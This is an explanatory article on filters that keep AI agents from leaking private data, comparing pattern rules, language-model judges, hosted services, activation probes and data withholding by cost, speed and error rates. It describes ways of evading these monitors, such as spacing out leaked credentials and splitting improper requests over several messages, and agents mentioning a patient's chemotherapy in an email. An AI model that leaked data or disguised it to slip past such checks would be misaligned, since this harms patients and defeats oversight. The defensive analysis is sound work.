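AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* shows regex and word filters as free in its European price list. A model-based filter for personal data costs about €0.17 per 1,000 text units, each of up to 1,000 characters. Google Cloud's *Sensitive Data Protection pricing* lists $3 per gibibyte inspected, after a free first gibibyte each month. Each request is billed for at least one kilobyte.

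The best recent figures for judges come from *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), which tested ways of finding patients' details in clinical notes. The language models cost between $0.0009 and $0.044 per note. The table below applies these prices to a million outputs, assuming that each is no longer than a thousand characters and costs as much to judge as a clinical note.

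| Check | Price for a million outputs |
|---|---|
| AWS regex and word filters | Free |
| Google's inspection service | Under $3 |
| AWS model-based filter for personal data | About €172 |
| Judge | $900 to $44,000 |

A judge that only answers yes or no about a short email could cost less than one that lists every identifier in a clinical note, but it could cost more if it also has to read a long policy and the record of the agent's work.

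The same study processed 49 notes one at a time. Regular expressions took less than a second in total, an entity recogniser with regular expressions took 3.5 seconds, and the language models took between 3.3 and 61.7 minutes. The longest time was due to repeated connection errors, not the model's own speed. A company that uses a hosted judge has to decide whether its agents should hold their messages or send them unchecked when the connection fails.

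### What cheaper models leave unchanged

Judges are likely to become much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that trend continued and applied to finding leaks, the $44,000 check would cost about $3,400 after one year and $260 after two. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024), AWS announced price cuts of 80% and 85% for two kinds of hosted, model-based filter.

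Low price is therefore a weak long-term argument for rules. Speed is a better one, because models can get cheaper without getting faster. Speed also lets a filter search the same text in several forms. In *PRISM*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) altered leaked credentials in eight ways and tested whether detectors still found them. Inserting a space after every fourth character cut the detection rate of detect-secrets, an open-source scanner, from 98.6% to 4.1%. A filter could remove the spaces, decode common encodings and search again. Ten searches at 0.20 ms each would add only 2 ms.

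A rule also gives the same verdict on the same text until someone edits it, while a hosted judge can change when its provider updates or retires the model. The company would then have to measure the judge's error rates again.

An auditor can check a rule's verdict by running the pattern on the text. AWS recommends logging the type of data found, the action taken and the destination, and raising an alarm when detections suddenly increase, which can indicate an attack. A judge's log can also include a reason, but that reason is generated text and may not be what produced the verdict.

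Finally, an organisation can use rules without sending private text to another model. Yashwant and colleagues point out that text sent to a hosted model can also end up in application logs and developers' debugging records. A clinic that sends every outgoing email to a hosted judge creates more copies of the information it wants to protect. This concern applies only to hosted judges. Privacy Filter and some small judges can run on the clinic's own computers, though a small model may be less accurate.

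### False alarms among a million outputs

Suppose an organisation's agents write a million outputs, of which 10,000 (1%) are leaks and 990,000 are harmless. Suppose also that its detectors have the error rates that El Yagoubi and colleagues measured in *AgentLeak*, where about half the test segments were leaks.

| | Patterns, including canaries | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks caught | 18% of 10,000 = 1,800 | 92.6% of 10,000 = 9,260 |
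| False alarms | 0.2% of 990,000 = 1,980 | 6.2% of 990,000 = 61,380 |
| Precision | 48% | 13% |
| Precision on the test set | 98.9% | 94.1% |

Precision is far lower than on the test set because harmless outputs are now 99 times as common as leaks. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

true alarms / false alarms = (r / f) × (b / (1 − b))

The first factor depends on the detector and is 90 for the patterns and about 15 for the judge. The second, which depends on the organisation, is 1 on a balanced test set and 1/99 here.

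The patterns' 48% precision is very uncertain because their false-positive rate of 0.2% corresponds to a single false alarm among roughly 500 harmless segments. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, so the million outputs could produce anywhere from 50 to 11,000 false alarms, and precision could be anywhere from 97% down to 14%. The judge's precision is less uncertain, at roughly 10% to 18%, because its estimate comes from about 31 false alarms.

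The 1% base rate is an assumption too. If the base rate were 27.2%, as it was for final answers in *AgentLeak*'s two-agent runs, the judge's precision would be 85%.

False alarms are expensive if people have to review them. Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each alert, or $1 per alert. Reviewing the patterns' alerts would cost $3,780. Reviewing the judge's would cost $70,640, which is more than running the most expensive judge in the price table. A lower false-positive rate would reduce the cost of review, but lower model prices wouldn't.

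The judge may still be worth the money. It catches 7,460 more leaks than the patterns and raises 59,400 more false alarms, or about eight for each additional leak. Reviewing nine extra alerts to stop one diagnosis from reaching an employer seems reasonable. It is harder to justify when the leak is an unnecessary field in a message between two of the clinic's own agents.

A stricter cut-off would produce fewer alerts. At *AgentLeak*'s strictest setting, the judge would catch 7,870 leaks and raise 11,880 false alarms among the million outputs, for a precision of 40%. It would miss 1,390 leaks that it catches at the usual setting.

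The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the filter does with a match. AWS suggests masking most kinds of sensitive data and blocking only the most serious, such as credentials and private keys. If the filter mistakes a ticket number for a social security number, masking hides only that number, while blocking the email may leave the customer without a reply.

### Three ways to combine rules and a judge

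A company that can't afford to run a judge on every output could run it only on the outputs that the patterns flag, which would be 3,780 instead of a million. The judge would remove most of the 1,980 false alarms, but it wouldn't check the 8,200 leaks that the patterns missed, so recall can't exceed 18%. This design suits a company that mainly wants fewer false alarms about card numbers and keys, but it wouldn't help one worried about disclosures of medical treatment.

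Another design blocks or masks whatever the patterns flag and sends everything else to the judge. Recall is then about 93%, but the judge reads 996,220 outputs, so the patterns reduce its work by only 0.4%. They are still useful because they catch a few leaks the judge would miss and keep any credentials they find from reaching a hosted judge.

The third design uses rules about context to choose which outputs the judge checks. For example, the judge might check an output only if it is going outside the company and the agent has opened a sensitive file during the task. Both facts are usually in the agent's tool records.

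The result depends on how many outputs the rules select and how many leaks are among them. Suppose the rules select 100,000 of the million outputs, and these contain 80% of the leaks. The judge then catches 7,408 leaks and raises 5,704 false alarms, for a recall of 74% and a precision of 56%. If the 100,000 selected outputs contain only 30% of the leaks, recall falls to 28%.

| Design | Outputs the judge reads | Leaks caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
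|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 0 | 1,800 | 1,980 | 18% | 48% |
| Judge alone | 1,000,000 | 9,260 | 61,380 | 93% | 13% |
| Judge reviews pattern matches | 3,780 | 1,720 | 120 | 17% | 93% |
| Patterns act first, judge reads the rest | 996,220 | 9,340 | 63,240 | 93% | 13% |
| Context rules select 80% of leaks | 100,000 | 7,408 | 5,704 | 74% | 56% |
| Context rules select 30% of leaks | 100,000 | 2,778 | 6,014 | 28% | 32% |

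These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The error rates from *AgentLeak* apply to the organisation's own outputs.
- The judge is as accurate on the outputs that the context rules select as on any others.
- The judge's false alarms are independent of the patterns' false alarms. This is doubtful, because a ticket number that looks like a social security number could mislead both.
- The overlap between the leaks that the judge and the patterns catch is the same as in *AgentLeak*.

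The shares of 80% and 30% are invented, and no experiment described here measures them. The real shares would vary a great deal between organisations. A rule that sends only external messages to the judge would include the clinic's email to John Smith's supervisor, but it would miss the message in Goel and Gurevych's experiment that told a colleague about an employee's prenatal screening. A rule based on sensitive files could select too much. The clinic's appointment agent opens a patient's record for nearly every task, so the rule would send almost everything to the judge.

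Running the patterns on the 900,000 unselected outputs would take almost no computing time. In the 80% case, those outputs contain 2,000 leaks. If the patterns caught 18% of them, they would find 360 more leaks and raise about 1,800 false alarms. Only one in six of these alerts would be correct, because the context rules have already removed most of the leaks from this group.

### Rescoring a pattern match by the words around it

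Cloudflare, a company that runs internet security services, uses a version of the first design in its DLP software. Weaver, Shen and Johnson, in *Improving Data Loss Prevention accuracy with AI-powered context analysis*, describe how it works:

1. A pattern finds a possible match, such as nine digits that could be a social security number.
2. The software removes the digits and uses a small language model to convert the surrounding text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
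3. It looks for similar embeddings among matches that the customer's administrators have already marked as correct or false.
4. It raises or lowers its confidence in the new match accordingly, and reports the match only if the confidence reaches the customer's chosen level.

If a company's invoices keep triggering the rule for social security numbers, an administrator can mark several of those matches as false. The software then assigns lower confidence to matches in similar text, even if the wording differs.

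This typically adds 400 ms to a request that contains a match, and as much as 1.5 seconds in rare cases. Requests without a match have no extra delay. If 3,780 of a million messages matched, the average delay would be about 1.5 ms per message. Weaver and colleagues report a significant reduction in false alarms over time in tests on their own employees' traffic, but give no figures. Like any version of the first design, the method can't find a leak that the patterns missed.

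Google's service also uses context to adjust its confidence in a match. In *Why context is the missing link in AI data security*, Ellis and Medvedev (2026) describe a customer who types "My order number is" followed by some digits. The software treats the digits as a harmless tracking number. If the customer types "wallet number" instead, it treats the context as financial and masks the same digits.

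Google's classifiers can also work without a pattern match. They recognise "My arm is broken and I can't use the touchscreen" as health information, but not "My wifi is broken". They could therefore catch some leaks that match no pattern, probably including the mention of chemotherapy in the clinic's email.

Both companies use "context" to mean the surrounding words, not the recipient. A filter that masked all health information would protect Smith's privacy in the email to his supervisor, but it would also make the confirmation to Smith himself less useful unless the clinic added a rule about the recipient.

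### Reading the model's internal activations

Some filters use computation the agent's model is already doing. *NeuroFilter*, by Das and Fioretto, examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Before the model starts to answer, the filter tries to detect requests for information that the user shouldn't have.

The researchers collect activations for proper and improper requests and train a probe, a simple classifier that gives each number a weight. For a new request with activations a, the probe computes

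s = w · a

where w is the list of weights. If s reaches a chosen cut-off, the agent refuses the request.

A patient attacker can spread an improper request over several harmless-looking messages. For conversations, the researchers therefore train the probe on how the activations change from one message to the next, then add up the scores. Most of the terms cancel:

w · (a₁ − a₀) + w · (a₂ − a₁) + … + w · (aₜ − aₜ₋₁) = w · (aₜ − a₀)

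The total measures how far the conversation has moved the model in the direction the probe associates with improper requests. It doesn't depend on the route the conversation took.

On single requests in an insurance scenario, the probe caught every attack and flagged no harmless requests. Llama Guard, a model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe, also caught every attack, but it flagged 75.7% of the harmless requests. In longer conversations, the probe again caught every attack, with a reported false-positive rate of 0.05%. Llama Guard missed 65% of those attacks and flagged every harmless conversation.

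The tests were easier than these results suggest. For the single requests, Das and Fioretto combined 80 prompts with 200 invented customer profiles to make 16,000 examples. No pair of prompt and profile appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same prompt could apparently appear in both with different profiles. The probe may therefore have recognised prompts it had already seen. That would not fully explain how well it did against live attackers who used other methods. With a suitable cut-off, it detected all the attacks of two such types within five messages. On a harder benchmark, where attackers split harmful requests into innocent-looking parts, its average accuracy was 87–89%.

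The reported false-positive rate of 0.05% for conversations is also puzzling, because the test set contained at most 800 harmless messages, so even one false alarm would give a rate of at least 0.125%. The figure could be an average over several tests, or a proportion of 0.05 (5%) mislabelled as a percentage. The difference matters when attacks are rare. If one conversation in a hundred were an attack and the probe caught them all, 95% of the conversations it flagged would be attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, but only 17% would be at a rate of 5%.

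The probe adds only 0.055 to 0.063 ms per message, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Llama Guard adds about 380 ms, and a firewall that uses language models to check inputs and outputs adds 2.82 seconds. However, the probe can take slightly longer than Llama Guard to stop an improper request, because the agent's large model has to process the request first.

A company can use such a probe only if it has access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models don't normally offer. It also needs a separate probe for each setting, because the directions that marked improper requests in the insurance and scheduling scenarios were almost unrelated. Probe accuracy also fell in many of the model's layers after the model was trained further. Probes take little compute to train, so the main work is collecting examples.

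*NeuroFilter*'s bigger limitation for everyday leaks is that it checks the request, not the answer. Smith's request to tell his supervisor about Thursday is proper, so even a perfect probe would let it through, and the agent could still mention chemotherapy in the email.

Tapwal and colleagues' *PRISM* filter monitors the output as the model writes it. A model copying a key assigns unusually high probability to each next character or word fragment. PRISM combines this signal with signs in the text itself to compute a risk score at every step, and can mask a fragment or stop the model before it finishes writing the key. With the filter, none of the 2,000 test tasks ended with a leaked credential, compared with 71.2% without it.

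That system gave the most weight to a pattern for strings that look like identifiers. A version that used only the text still held leakage to 1.4% in a test on 200 tasks, so much of the protection came from features that an ordinary filter could also use. The full version raised some false alarms in that smaller test, with a precision of 86.4%. The method targets copied credentials, and these results give no evidence that it would recognise a mention of someone's illness.

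### Withholding data that the task does not need

An agent can't disclose a record it never received. If the clinic's calendar tool returns only Smith's name and appointment time, the agent has no diagnosis to copy or paraphrase. The clinic then doesn't need a detector for that disclosure, and withholding the diagnosis doesn't change the agent's writing style. The supervisor could still infer the treatment from other facts, such as the clinic's timetable.

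The rule that limits the calendar tool is simple because the diagnosis has its own field in the database, so a program can leave it out without interpreting language. Once the agent has put the diagnosis into a sentence, even a good judge will sometimes miss it.

Some tasks require a private value that the model doesn't have to see. Yashwant and colleagues replace each private value with a numbered placeholder, so the model can still tell two people apart and the surrounding software can restore the real values afterwards. For example, an agent could write an email to `PERSON_1`, and the mail program could insert the name. This method depends on finding the private values, which is easier in database fields than in free text.

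Withholding too much data stops agents from doing their work. The masking prototype in *AgentLeak* cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but it also reduced task completion from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because it masked data that some agents legitimately needed. When El Yagoubi and colleagues prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data in 50 other scenarios, task success dropped to between 35% and 65%. The firewall that Das and Fioretto tested removed every important detail, including those the task required, and completion fell from 100% to zero.

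These losses can be as large as those from false alarms. If each of the million outputs were a separate task, a drop of 4.7 percentage points would mean 47,000 more failures, compared with the judge's 61,380 false alarms. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 8.2 points for the drop. Better lists of what each agent needs should reduce the loss, but the judge's false alarms would fall only if its error rate did.

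Withholding also makes a later filter less useful. If it reduced the 10,000 leaks in the same proportion as in the prototype, about 760 would remain. A judge that checked all million outputs would catch about 705 of them and raise about 61,950 false alarms, a precision of about 1%. It would make more sense to use the judge only where the agent still has to handle sensitive data.

Many tasks are like this. An agent that searches a manager's mailbox can't know which messages are relevant until it has opened some of them. The agent that passed a customer's request to two partners needed the address for one and the payment status for the other, so withholding either would have prevented part of the work. A company could give each partner's message to a separate agent with access to only the relevant fields. That wouldn't help in the lease negotiation, because the agent that bargains with the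 landlord may need to know the highest acceptable rent to keep its offers below it.
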